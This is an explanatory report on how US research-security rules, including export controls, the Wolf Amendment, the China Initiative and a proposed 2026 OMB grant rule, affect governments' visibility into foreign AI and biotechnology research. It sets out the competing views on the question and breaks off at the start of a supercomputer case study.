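# How Research Restrictions Affect What Governments Can See of Foreign AI and Biotechnology Research

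## How governments follow foreign research, and which rules restrict it

Governments follow scientific research in other countries, partly to learn from it and partly to judge whether a rival is close to developing a new weapon or industry. Much of what they know comes from ordinary scientific exchange, such as published papers, conference talks, visiting researchers and shared data, and intelligence agencies add to it.

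The same governments also restrict research exchanges with other countries. They screen visas, require licences for sensitive exports and bar grant-holders from working with certain foreign institutions. Officials call much of this "research security", meaning rules that are supposed to stop foreign states from exploiting research. They worry most about dual-use research, which has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful applications. Artificial intelligence and biotechnology are the leading examples today.

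Rules that stop scientists from sharing knowledge abroad can also stop them from learning about foreign research. An American physicist who is barred from working with a fusion laboratory in Hefei gives nothing away there, but also learns nothing about what the laboratory is building. Analysts disagree about how often this happens, how much it matters and which government is to blame when it does.

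### What there is to see

Visibility is how well a government can tell what research exists abroad, how advanced it is and where it is heading. It has four layers, and a government can see one layer without seeing the next. The shallowest is existence, which means knowing that a laboratory, programme or machine is there. Capability is how well it works, and intent is what its makers mean to do with it. Know-how, also called tacit knowledge, is the unwritten skill that makes it work.

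American satellites photographed Soviet biological plants for years, so Western governments knew the plants existed. But they knew little else, and grasped the scale of the weapons programme behind the plants only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

Know-how is easy to overlook because so little of it is written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists who were trying to build a new type of gas laser, and found nobody who had managed it from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in touch with someone who already had a working one. A government that lacks information about foreign know-how may wrongly assume that a rival can repeat whatever appears in print, or may miss that a rival has become good at something that looks hard in published papers.

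### The channels

Governments learn about foreign research through several channels, of which papers and patents are the broadest. These show that work exists and roughly how good it is, but with a delay. Patent offices, for example, usually publish an application 18 months after filing. Authors' affiliations and funding acknowledgements hint at intent. Collecting and analysing such legally available material, along with tenders and job advertisements, is called open-source intelligence, which is unrelated to open-source software. The country doing the research can close this channel by classifying the work, vetting manuscripts or putting secrecy orders on patents. A government following the research from abroad can also close it, usually through neglect, when it stops paying for translators and subscriptions. For years American scholars could buy the CIA's translations of foreign media through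 World News Connection, but the service shut at the end of 2013.

Co-authors and visiting researchers learn things that nobody writes down. Someone who spends a month in a foreign laboratory sees which instruments are unused, which experiments failed and what the best scientists there want to do next. Of the open channels, collaboration and visits reveal the most about intentions and know-how. They are also the channel through which know-how leaks most easily, so research security rules tend to start with them. The visitor's government can refuse to pay for the trip or punish undisclosed ties, and the host government can refuse the visit or hold its own scientists' passports.

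Foreign students exchange knowledge with their hosts as visitors do, but over years rather than weeks. A doctoral student takes skills home, while supervisors and classmates learn how the student's former institution works and which subjects it favours. Since 2020, a presidential proclamation has kept many Chinese graduate students out of the United States because of their ties to institutions that support China's military. Conferences show where a field is going, often months before the papers appear, and an expert in the audience can ask about what the speaker left out. Governments can close both channels by refusing visas to foreigners or by stopping their own students and researchers from travelling abroad.

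Shared databases offer detail that no single paper contains. Some hold scientific data, such as genome sequences. Others hold journals, company records or government tenders, from which an analyst can work out who is buying what. Analysts can use these databases to learn what research exists and what capabilities a country has, and can sometimes infer its intent from tenders. Database operators can block foreign users. The US National Institutes of Health has done so for controlled-access data (research data, usually about people, released only to approved users), and Chinese providers have done so for some journals and business records.

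Benchmark lists, of which the Top500 list of supercomputers is the best known, rank machines or programs by their results on a common test. They measure capability more exactly than any other public source, but they show little about what a machine is used for, since one that simulates weather can get the same score as one that simulates warheads. They also depend on owners choosing to submit results. Owners can stop submitting, and organisers can exclude entrants.

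Trade is an often overlooked source of information about foreign research. A supplier knows what a foreign laboratory orders, in what quantity and often for what use, and the supplier's service engineers go inside the building. Governments learn some of this from export licence applications, which require the exporter to name the end user and the end use. Investors also see accounts and plans. A ban on sales or investment ends this access, and buyers can limit it themselves by switching to domestic suppliers or buying through front companies.

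Testing a released product requires no cooperation from its maker. In September 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a processor that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made with a more advanced process than many in Washington thought it could use at scale. Anyone can also download, run and test an open-weight model, which is an AI model whose trained parameters are publicly available. Testers learn only about the capabilities that the maker chose to release. Makers can prevent foreign testing by keeping products in their home country or blocking foreign users, and the testers' own government can prevent it by banning imports and downloads.

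Espionage can in principle reach every layer, and it is sometimes the only source of information about intent. But it is expensive, its coverage is patchy, and counterintelligence constantly works against it. It is also a limited substitute for the open channels, because an agency has to know where to direct its spies and needs scientists who can interpret what they bring back. Many of those scientists developed their judgement through papers, visits and conferences.

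Because each channel provides different kinds of information, a restriction can cause losses that don't show up in the obvious measures. A ban on joint projects may leave the number of readable papers unchanged while knowledge of researchers' intentions and methods gradually declines. Scientists may still be free to talk under a ban on sales, but service engineers, the only group who knew how well the machines ran, may lose access to them.

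### American restrictions from 2011 to 2022

Export controls, the oldest of the instruments, require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign persons. This affects universities because the law counts it as an export when an American professor explains a controlled technique to a foreign student in Boston. The Commerce Department also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. Officials often review applications for these licences with a presumption of refusal. The list has included Chinese supercomputing centres since 2015.

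In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which forbade NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to spend appropriated money on bilateral collaboration with China or any Chinese-owned company unless a statute specifically authorised it. Congress has renewed it as a rider to annual spending acts, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). Because the ban covered only bilateral work, NASA scientists could still take part in multinational projects with Chinese members. Later versions also allowed bilateral contact if NASA certified to Congress that it carried no risk of technology transfer. NASA used this exception in late 2023 so that its researchers could apply to study lunar samples from China's Chang'e-5 mission.

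The Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to combat economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors later also charged a number of academics, many of them of Chinese descent, with hiding from American grant agencies that they held Chinese posts or funding. Some of these cases collapsed. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a month later the department ended the programme, conceding that it had fed a perception of bias. The Initiative deterred collaboration without outlawing it, because a scientist with a lawful Chinese partner could still fear prosecution over a badly completed form.

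On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department issued rules requiring exporters to get licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American citizens and residents also needed licences to support advanced chip production there. The rules were meant to slow Chinese chipmaking, but within days they also led American toolmakers to withdraw staff who had been working inside Chinese plants.

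### The proposed grant rule of 29 May 2026

The widest restriction on contact is still a proposal. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that supervises federal spending, published it jointly with 41 grantmaking agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026). It would rewrite the conditions on more than $1 trillion in grants and other assistance, according to the American Council on Education's summary, *Office of Management and Budget Government-Wide Regulations for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). Most of the proposal covers other matters, such as review of awards by political appointees and wider powers to end grants, but Section 200.220 covers foreign research.

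Under that section, recipients of federal grants or subawards could not spend the money on bilateral or multilateral projects or agreements with a covered foreign country or entity. The ban would also cover travel and indirect costs, the share of a grant that pays for buildings and administration, so a university could not use that share to support a prohibited project. The ban would not apply to collaborations funded entirely from other sources.

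American security rules often name "countries of concern", and the list differs from rule to rule. Here the Office of Management and Budget gives no list, but covers any country that federal law or an executive order designates as a foreign adversary, as a "country of particular concern", or as subject to sanctions or restrictions relating to national security, defence or intelligence. The law firm Debevoise's summary, *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026), gives China, Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and North Korea as examples. Saudi Arabia is probably included because the State Department uses "country of particular concern" for severe violators of religious freedom, a designation that has little to do with research.

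Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department science official now at the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, told Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, that the third category might even include allies. He cited the limits that the Biden administration placed on semiconductor exports to 17 European Union countries in its last days. The Commerce Department abandoned those limits in May 2025, so the example shows how loose the category's wording is, not which countries it would cover now.

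Covered entities include any organization that a covered country owns or controls, that appears on certain federal lists, or that is affiliated with a covered country's military, intelligence or security services. China's leading universities are state institutions, so on a plain reading nearly all of them would fall into the first category, whatever they study.

OMB presents the section as a way of applying the Wolf Amendment's approach uniformly, and both ACE and Debevoise describe it as an extension of the amendment. Zhang finds little similarity between the two, and the texts bear that out:

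| | Wolf Amendment | Proposed section 200.220 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | NASA and the Office of Science and Technology Policy | Recipients of awards from nearly all grantmaking agencies |
| Foreign side | China and Chinese-owned companies | Every covered country and entity |
| Form of contact | Bilateral only | Bilateral and multilateral |
| Money | Agency spending generally | Grants, cooperative agreements and other assistance |

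Extending the restrictions from bilateral to multilateral collaborations most affects what governments can see of foreign research, because American scientists still meet Chinese colleagues in large consortia without either government having to arrange it. Stand Up for Science argued in its formal comment that one Chinese member could oblige every federally funded American to leave a consortium. The group thought it unrealistic to expect the other partners to leave too, so the consortium would continue with its Chinese members but without those Americans.

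The usual example is particle physics, where federal grants pay for American work at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Zhang reports that the rule could cut off those grants. *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out...* (Song, 2026) describes a physicist who helped discover the Higgs boson there and believes the rule would have stifled that work. In fusion, Donovan expected no effect on the money Congress appropriates directly for ITER, the international reactor project, but grants for work connected with EAST, the Chinese reactor in Hefei, would suffer. An American who works on EAST gets an inside view of a leading Chinese energy project that would be hard to get by reading about it.

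An activity would be exempt only if a statute expressly authorises it or if the head of the agency (or a designee) finds that it "does not pose a risk to national security and is in the national interest". Because an official would have to find both, the second exception, read literally, would exclude a project that carries even a small risk, however valuable the information it yields about a foreign programme. In its explanation of the section, OMB cites national security and the integrity of programmes but does not weigh what the government learns through the collaborations the section would end.

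Experience with the Wolf Amendment suggests that few people would ask for exceptions anyway. According to an analysis Zhang cites, the paperwork "heavily discourages" NASA's leaders from proposing projects with China, however useful. Donovan predicted that universities would be similarly cautious, limiting their foreign involvement and seeking federal approval only when they had to. If so, the rule would also reduce contact that it permits.

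The proposal would also let a grant pay for a conference only if the agency had expressly approved attendance and written it into the award, as ACE notes. This would apply to meetings in the United States as well as abroad. Agencies would follow a "domestic-first framework", funding the foreign part of a project only if it is justified and in the national interest. Foreign organisations could still be subrecipients or contractors. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, introduced a bill in May 2026 that goes further in one respect. According to Zhang, it would bar researchers from working with any organisation on the government's restricted lists for as long as they hold a federal grant.

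### The fundamental research exclusion

Export controls would restrict much university research if they applied in full, because so many people in American laboratories are foreign. The fundamental research exclusion prevents this. It goes back to a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985, and the Commerce and State Departments have each written a version into their export rules. Basic and applied research falls outside the licensing system if scientists ordinarily publish the results and share them widely. But under the State Department's version, federally funded research loses the exclusion when specific access and dissemination controls apply to the results.

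Stand Up for Science argued that the ban on collaborations would "disqualify" grant-funded research from the exclusion. If it did, a professor might need a licence before discussing routine but technically sensitive results with a foreign postdoctoral researcher, and the two departments would face many more applications. This would limit what governments can see of foreign research more than the ban itself, because it would affect conversations with people from countries that the ban does not cover.

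The argument is plausible but far from certain to succeed. Section 200.220 limits whom grant money may support but not what researchers publish, and the exclusion depends mainly on publication. An agency or a court could well decide that the exclusion survives. OMB's explanation of the section does not settle the question, and until someone does, cautious university lawyers would probably advise their scientists to assume that the exclusion does not survive.

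### Where the rule stood in December 2026

OMB took comments until 13 July, received nearly half a million, and planned to have the rule in force by 1 October. Congress then passed a stopgap spending act, which President Trump signed on 2 September, that forbids OMB to finalise the rule, or any substantially similar one, on or before 11 December 2026. The Congressional Research Service points out that the act does not stop OMB from doing so afterwards.

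The rule was not final as of 7 December. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up* reports that OMB had said nothing publicly about its review of the comments, although a consultation with tribal leaders in early November suggested that work was continuing. Senator Susan Collins and some House Democrats supported a longer pause, which might be included in a spending bill still under negotiation. A final rule generally cannot take effect until 30 days after publication, so even one published soon would not bind grant-holders before mid-January 2027.

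Lawsuits may delay the ban further. OMB relies mainly on a 1990 law that lets one of its officials set "financial management policies and requirements" for the executive branch. According to the Congressional Research Service, no federal court appears to have decided whether that power extends to universities and other bodies outside government. If it does, OMB could later tighten the ban by amending its own regulation, and the change would bind grant-holders without new rules from the agencies that adopted that regulation.

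According to *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* (Ngun, 2026), several agencies have already put elements of the unfinished rule into their own policies and award terms, including new limits on international collaboration. Ngun is policy director at the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns against the rule, but also reports that the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research, scaled back some of its changes. The pause binds OMB but does not clearly bind an agency that acts alone.

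### Why the evidence comes mostly from the United States and China

The United States and China publish more research than any other countries, and for years each was the other's largest scientific partner. Both have since restricted that contact. The United States documents its restrictions in public draft rules, court filings and congressional reports, so outsiders can date each measure and compare the periods before and after it. China publishes much less about its reasons. As a result, more has been written about what Americans can no longer see in China than about what Chinese officials can no longer see in the United States, though those officials face the same problem when they try to judge American AI laboratories. Allies face a similar problem on a smaller scale. A European ministry that relies on its scientists' American contacts could lose sight of American work because of a US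 rule written with China in mind.

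## Three views of what restrictions do to visibility

American and Chinese scientists work together less than they did ten years ago, and few people deny it. The disagreement is about what the US government lost as a result. Critics of the restrictions think Washington now knows less about Chinese research, and that this is dangerous. Supporters think it lost little worth having, or that the loss is justified because the restrictions keep American knowledge out of Chinese weapons. A third view is that China itself is responsible, because the state has become more secretive and its scientists need foreign partners less.

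Specialists still disagree about how restrictions affect visibility. In November 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published experts on both sides in *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* As the title suggests, most of the debate is about which country gains more from joint research. Critics of the restrictions often write about visibility directly, but supporters seldom do, so readers have to infer their view from what they say about technology leaking out.

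### Critics: a government that restricts contact ends up less informed

Denis Simon, a specialist in Chinese science policy, and Caroline Wagner, who studies international research networks, make the fullest case against the restrictions in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less confrontational American foreign policy, published the paper in November 2025. They argue that US policy rests on an outdated belief that America leads in science and China imitates or steals. Contact would mostly carry knowledge out of the United States if that were true, but it also brings knowledge in if Chinese laboratories are ahead.

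Simon and Wagner think Chinese laboratories are ahead in many fields. Their follow-up, the Quincy Institute's *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness In US Research Collaboration* (2026), relies on the Nature Index, which ranks institutions by their papers in selected leading journals. Chinese institutions held all the top ten places in chemistry and eight of the top ten in the physical sciences. In the applied sciences, Chinese researchers produced 56% of the world total and Americans about 10%.

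Wagner and Simon admit that these categories are too broad and need refining. They don't discuss another problem, which is that the index counts published papers, so foreigners can already see any Chinese lead it shows. The case for contact therefore has to rest on what the papers leave out.

Simon and Wagner call selective collaboration a "visibility mechanism". A scientist who talks regularly to a colleague in China may hear about a new method long before it appears in print, and may notice when good researchers move between groups. They say joint work in materials science taught Americans what Chinese laboratories could do, even when it led to no American product. The US Geological Survey's partnership with the China Earthquake Administration improved warning systems in both countries. Simon and Wagner add that such projects also give insight into China's data collection, a benefit they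 consider neglected.

They also claim that this kind of knowledge often outperforms intelligence collection and costs less. They argue that if a government relies on clandestine sources alone, its understanding of foreign research is more fragile and often comes later. This is their boldest claim and the one with the least support. They cite no case in which a co-author or visitor noticed something that intelligence agencies had missed. Such cases would be hard to document, because agencies rarely publish their failures and scientists rarely record informal conversations. The claim may well be right, but outsiders have no way to check it.

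Their argument that the United States loses more knowledge than China when joint projects end is easier to test. American science is mostly published in English in journals that Chinese researchers read. They argue that Chinese scientists keep learning from those journals after the projects end, while Americans lose the collaborations that used to give them early notice of Chinese advances.

Simon and Wagner worry most about manufacturing. Metal 3D printing, advanced robotics and flexible electronics improve through large production runs, which China can carry out faster and at greater scale than anyone else. Much of what engineers learn in those runs is know-how, little of which reaches journals. Simon and Wagner say that without joint projects or exchanges, American companies and officials risk "technological surprise", in which a cheaper process or better material from China disrupts supply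 chains before anyone in the United States notices it.

China's government evidently thinks this kind of watching is worth paying for. According to the Quincy Institute's *China's Evolving Strategy for International Science and Technology Cooperation* (2026), the latest detailed official count listed 141 Chinese science diplomats in 69 offices across 46 countries. They maintain links with foreign laboratories and universities, look for scientific trends, and report home on export controls and research security rules. The brief also warns that if China becomes the place where the world's scientists go to collaborate, the United States will see less of everyone's new research, including work by Europeans and Southeast Asians who used to come to American laboratories.

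#### The loss of lawful contact

Critics add that the restrictions end far more contact than they forbid. According to a March 2026 editorial in *Science*, which Wagner and Simon quote in their follow-up, American researchers have to guess which Chinese collaborations are acceptable and can suffer severely if they guess wrong. Cautious scientists therefore drop projects that no rule prohibits. The organisers of *Critical Issues in the US-China Science and Technology Relationship*, a 2024 Hoover Institution event at Stanford, likewise described "pain, mistrust, and a climate of fear" after the China Initiative.

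A restriction can reduce what the United States sees of foreign research without protecting any secrets. When a seismologist gives up a harmless project out of fear, for example, the country loses a source of information. Even supporters of restrictions have little reason to defend that loss.

Vague boundaries make the problem worse. Remco Zwetsloot of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out in 2020 that any agency that wanted to wall off artificial intelligence would first have to define it. He said this is hard because AI consists of many methods and is used in many fields and industries.

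#### Sacks's warning

Zwetsloot made that remark in Axios' *The stakes of a swift U.S.-China decoupling* (January 2020), which also contains one of the earlier warnings about lost visibility. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, said it could be "really dangerous" for the United States to have no view of technological progress in China. She named gene editing and AI, which she expected to change society fundamentally. She thought the consequences for humanity could be dire if the two countries went down completely different paths.

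Simon and Wagner want contact because China is ahead and Americans can learn from it, whereas Sacks feared that two powerful countries would each develop a dangerous technology without knowing what the other was doing. That danger would exist even if China were behind, so a reader who doubts the Nature Index figures can still accept her argument. In the same article, she acknowledged that others had exploited the openness of the American system, and she wanted to know whether the country could stay open and become more resilient.

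Axios also described a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON found cases of coercion, deception and theft in American research and thought the situation was getting worse. It still advised against walling off areas of fundamental research, because it thought existing rules on ethics and disclosure could deal with the problem. Its other reasons were the general benefits of openness and of foreign talent, so the report supports the critics' policy more than their claim about visibility.

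#### Science that makes secrets harder to keep

Scientific contact also helps governments monitor nuclear activity, according to Norbert Holtkamp, a physicist and former deputy director of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory. He was speaking in an interview with the Hoover Institution, the Stanford think tank where he is now a fellow. Scientists from many countries developed methods for measuring earthquakes that also detect underground nuclear tests. Shared, unclassified data on nuclear reactions can help train the inspectors who check other countries' nuclear programmes.

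In these examples, scientists build a method together rather than visit foreign laboratories and report back. Governments then use the method to detect what other governments would prefer to hide. A state that withdrew from such work would lose some influence over verification tools, even if it had never learned anything from a particular colleague. But the examples come from seismology and nuclear physics, where a nuclear test shakes the ground and a reactor needs physical fuel. Biology and AI offer few signals like these, so the benefit may not extend to the fields that worry governments most today.

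Holtkamp also stressed how much innovation depends on know-how, and the point applies to visibility too. If Americans need to be present to learn a technique, they probably also need to be present to judge how well someone else has mastered it.

None of these critics wants unlimited contact. Simon and Wagner would still ban joint work in the most sensitive areas, such as hypersonic weapons and advanced cryptography. Such a ban is prudent. But it leaves a gap in their argument, because a military surprise would do the most damage in those areas, where they too would leave the government to rely on its spies and analysts.

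### Supporters: little is lost, or the loss is worth bearing

The first concern of those who support restrictions is that knowledge flows out of the United States. The most active of them in Congress is the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In its 2024 report *CCP on the Quad*, which Simon and Wagner quote to criticise, the committee described joint research as a way "to acquire U.S. technology and expertise". It said that academic cooperation disguised this, and that some of the knowledge reached blacklisted organisations that serve China's defence and security apparatus.

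The committee's staff counted nearly 9,000 papers with Chinese co-authors and funding from the Defense Department or American intelligence agencies. More than 2,000 of the papers funded by the Defense Department had co-authors with direct ties to China's defence research and industry. In its second report, *Fox in the Henhouse* (September 2025), the committee found about 1,400 newer papers from Defense Department projects with Chinese partners, over half of them involving organisations linked to the defence sector.

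These figures show that American military money paid for work with people close to the Chinese military, but not what either side learned. Both governments can read the finished papers, so the dispute is about what the co-authors told each other during the work, which a count of papers cannot measure. Wagner and Simon object that officials equate co-authorship with a transfer of capability. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who treats co-authorship as proof that Americans gained insight into China.

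The committee has also opposed the Science and Technology Agreement, the main framework for official scientific contact between the United States and China. The two countries signed it in 1979 and renewed it in December 2024, adding duties to share data and give reciprocal access. The moderator of a Quincy Institute discussion that month, *Rekindling the U.S. China ST Relationship Challenges and Opportunities* (2024), recalled that the committee had criticised renewal because it thought China benefited too much.

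#### Who gains more from a joint project

In comments sent to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in March 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, gave a reason why the benefits might be so uneven. It argued that basic research in China still lags behind because the state underinvested in it for years and regulation held it back, so an American grant or database does relatively more for a Chinese institution than for an American one. It gave the example of NIH's genetic databases, which Chinese scholars could use for far less than it would cost to build their own.

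The foundation also argues that joint projects have often helped the Chinese military by accident. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese state pools commercial and military innovation to modernise its armed forces. The foundation considers Chinese biotechnology inseparable from the military, which is a major funder of genetic research. It also cites a congressional investigation from January 2026, which found that Chinese military institutions had standing access to supercomputers supported by the National Science Foundation.

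The foundation acknowledges that joint programmes advanced some NIH-funded genetic research, but it does not consider what American officials might learn about Chinese biology from them. Its claim that China lags also conflicts with Simon and Wagner's claim that China leads, partly because they measure different things. The foundation notes that nearly half of the new drug molecules that entered human trials in the first half of 2025 came from Chinese companies, so it accepts that China is strong in drug development while doubting its basic research. Simon and Wagner point to China's rising share of the most cited papers, which is hard to reconcile with a general lag in basic science. Still, an average across all fields would not show whether a particular American laboratory would learn less from Chinese scientists than it would teach them.

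#### Nothing to gain

Frank Wolf, the Virginia congressman for whom the Wolf Amendment is named, told *Science* in 2011 that the United States had nothing to gain from dealing with the Chinese. If he was right, the amendment could not have taken away any visibility worth having. His claim looked more plausible in 2011 than in 2023, when NASA scientists wanted lunar samples that only China had.

OMB presents its proposed grant rule as an extension of Wolf's approach. It cites national security and the integrity of federal programmes as reasons for the rule, but does not mention the loss of information. It may have judged the information worthless, or may not have thought about it.

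In May 2026, some members of Congress sought to go further by introducing the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, which would stop American researchers from using federal money to work with blacklisted Chinese entities. According to *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that relies on reporting in *Science*, the ban would cover joint projects, co-authored papers, data sharing, personnel exchanges and joint supervision of students. It would close most of the channels that carry know-how between American researchers and those entities.

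#### What China let its partners see

A stronger argument is that China's foreign partners never saw the work that mattered. Much of the material for this argument comes from Anna Puglisi, a Hoover Institution scholar and former American counterintelligence official. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Nature of the Geopolitical Challenge* (2025), she called for consequences when Chinese partners withhold data, refuse access to facilities or hide the real affiliations of scientists working in the United States. If Chinese partners often do these things, American collaborators see largely what China has chosen to show them.

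The Soviet biological weapons programme offers some support for this view. Western biologists met Soviet colleagues at conferences through the 1970s and 1980s without learning the programme's scale. Open science can also mislead, because visitors to a friendly laboratory doing respectable work may feel reassured about a field whose serious military work happens elsewhere.

But this argument covers only part of what governments want to know. Visitors to a civilian laboratory who learn nothing about weapons may still find out how good the country's chemists are, how well its instruments work and where its best students want to go. Those facts help an analyst judge what the military laboratories could achieve. In fields such as AI, companies and universities do much of the leading work, so civilian laboratories may be more important to see than military ones.

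Puglisi also argued that a professor who receives funding and students from a collaboration benefits personally, but the university or the country may not. Similarly, an American who spends a month in Shanghai may learn roughly what a laboratory there is planning, but no American official will know unless someone asks. Critics of the restrictions have not really answered this problem. Puglisi said Chinese law obliges citizens to give their government information and data on request, whatever restrictions others have placed on it. The Chinese government can therefore obtain what its scientists know more reliably than the US government can. Simon and Wagner's visibility mechanism helps the US government only if scientists' knowledge reaches officials, and they do not show how often it does.

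#### Other means, and the price of time

Anyone who accepts less contact must assume that the government can learn enough in other ways. It has satellites, intercepted communications and human agents, and its analysts can still read whatever China publishes. An agent inside a military institute can report on work that no foreign professor would see. But outsiders cannot judge how well these sources work, for the same reason they cannot test the claim that scientists do better than spies.

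Supporters can also concede the full loss of visibility and still defend the restrictions. Suppose that ending a joint project delays a Chinese weapon by two years but leaves American analysts less certain about its design. A defence planner might happily accept that trade-off, because seeing a weapon early is little comfort if American grants helped to build it. This is the best argument for the restrictions, but it depends on whether they cause a delay. Simon and Wagner doubt that they do, since Chinese science kept advancing, and even sped up, while collaboration with the United States shrank. But China might have advanced faster still with American help.

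Puglisi wants to keep some contact, and said that closing "our eyes or closing our doors" would only benefit China. She wants true reciprocity, with penalties for partners who do not provide it. The threat of a restriction could then increase visibility, because a Chinese institution that wanted to keep its American partners would have to open its laboratories to them. Simon and Wagner want much the same thing and would allow no project without reciprocal access. Holtkamp and Puglisi, who weigh the risks differently, have proposed with Thom Mason that the United States speed up checks on research with trusted allies. The moderates on each side disagree less than the congressional debate suggests.

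### China's own part in the loss

American rules may have little to do with the loss of visibility if Chinese research would have become harder to see anyway. Few people make this their main argument. Most of the evidence for it comes from critics and supporters of the restrictions, who mention China's role while arguing about something else. This view combines two different causes, secrecy and growth.

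Puglisi said that China has organised its research system in ways that conflict with the norms of transparency, reciprocity and sharing on which international science depends. Holtkamp said that until about twenty years ago, scientists widely agreed that collaboration on basic research was a common good. He said that some countries, which he did not name, then began to exploit American innovations and close off their own research, and that stricter American rules followed. If China was one of them and his account is right, the restrictions were a response to a loss of visibility that had already begun, and lifting them would not reopen Chinese laboratories.

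Beijing has tightened its controls since then, with a Data Security Law in 2021 and a broader counter-espionage law in 2023. The Quincy Institute's 2026 brief on China's strategy, though generally critical of American restrictions, reports that political controls, ideological oversight and strict data rules make foreign researchers hesitant to commit to China.

Growth can make a country's research less visible to foreigners without anyone hiding anything. A country with few good laboratories needs foreign partners for equipment, training and access to journals. Once it has plenty of its own, it does more of its work without foreigners present. According to Simon and Wagner, more than 35% of Chinese papers had a foreign co-author in 2000, and fewer than 18% did in 2023. They conclude that China still finds collaboration useful but usually no longer needs it.

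The share of a country's papers with foreign co-authors can fall while the number of such papers rises. If the country's output grows tenfold and the share halves, the number of joint papers still grows fivefold. Foreigners then have more contacts with the country's researchers but see a smaller part of its research. Since both descriptions are true, people on either side can cite the one that supports their view.

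*China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that papers with an author based in China rose from about 4% of those in elite journals in 2003 to 27% in 2022, and to nearly half in chemistry. Over roughly the same period, the number of scientists returning to China each year rose from 31 to 1,409. More than half of the nearly 10,000 who returned came from the United States. How their return affects visibility is uncertain. Their friends in American laboratories may still hear from them, but can't ask them questions in person as easily as when they worked in the same building.

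Chinese scientists also publish more of their work in journals based in China, most of which appear in Chinese. Simon and Wagner list this among the causes of reduced American awareness. In its 2026 brief, the Quincy Institute interprets it as an effort to raise the standing of Chinese journals, not as a withdrawal from world science. In either case, a foreign government could hire people to read the papers. Neither American restrictions nor Chinese secrecy explains whatever part of this loss comes from a shortage of translators in Washington.

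#### Which came first

The dates give some support to the idea that China's policy developed independently. Beijing adopted "indigenous innovation" as a slogan in 2005 and 2006, and launched Made in China 2025, its plan to lead in ten industries, in 2015. Both came before the China Initiative and the chip controls of 2022. But according to the Quincy Institute brief, Chinese research continued to rely heavily on foreign networks, companies and returning scientists in the years after 2006. In the brief's account, American controls on Chinese telecommunications and semiconductor firms later helped convince Beijing that other countries could use its technological dependence against it.

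Chinese scientists also responded to American pressure. Simon and Wagner report that by 2019, surveys found them increasingly reluctant to apply for grants with American partners because they feared delays, damage to their reputations or accusations of disloyalty. Some universities quietly discouraged joint papers in sensitive areas. Simon and Wagner describe a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's steps to protect itself as hostile. When a laboratory in Wuhan stops answering emails from a scientist in Michigan, the scientist cannot tell whether the cause is a Chinese official, an American investigation, lack of interest or all three.

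China also continues to cooperate with other countries on science. Its current five-year plan calls for both self-reliance and "high-level open cooperation". In 2025 Chinese officials reported 119 intergovernmental agreements covering science and technology, and participation in more than 60 very large international projects. According to the Quincy Institute brief, these totals mix very different kinds of agreement. Even so, if Chinese scientists are still seeking partners in Europe, Southeast Asia and the Middle East, general secrecy cannot fully explain why Americans in particular see less.

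If growth is the main cause, critics could not promise that lifting the restrictions would restore the earlier visibility of Chinese research, nor could supporters promise that keeping them would slow China down. Chinese experts made the second point in Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), saying that the American curbs were unlikely to deal a fatal blow to Chinese science. *Global Times* is a state newspaper and would be expected to print this, but Simon and Wagner reached a similar conclusion from American and international data.

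### The questions in dispute

People on all sides accept some of the same facts and could agree on many policies. They disagree about visibility because they answer four questions differently.

1. **Did restrictions cause the loss?** Contact might have fallen because of American rules, fear of American investigators, Chinese policy or the growth of Chinese science. Each of these would leave a different pattern across dates, fields and partner countries.

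2. **Did contact reveal what mattered?** American scientists may have learned about the capabilities and plans of important Chinese programmes, or only about work that China was content to show them. It also matters how much of what they learned ever reached their government.

3. **Do substitutes work?** A government that loses collaborators can turn to published papers, product tests, allied scientists or spies. These may provide the same information, or they may leave gaps in know-how and intent that nobody notices until too late.

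4. **How does the loss weigh against slower transfer?** The answer depends on how far a restriction really delays a rival and on what a mistaken judgement about that rival would cost. It could easily differ between a fusion reactor, a genetic database and an AI model.

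## Supercomputers: did export controls make China hide its machines?

Supercomputers are the easiest case for checking whether restrictions reduce visibility, because their owners used to publish exact test results and outsiders can tell when they stopped. Chinese laboratories eagerly entered their machines in the world ranking until the newest ones stopped appearing there, and many Western specialists blamed American export controls. But in June 2026 a Chinese machine took first place with the controls still in force.

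### The TOP500 list and the Linpack test

Computer scientists in Germany and the United States have published the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers every June and November since 1993. To be listed, a machine's owner runs a standard test called Linpack and submits the result through a website. Jack Dongarra, the American computer scientist who introduced the test and co-founded the list, described this process in the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* in 2022.

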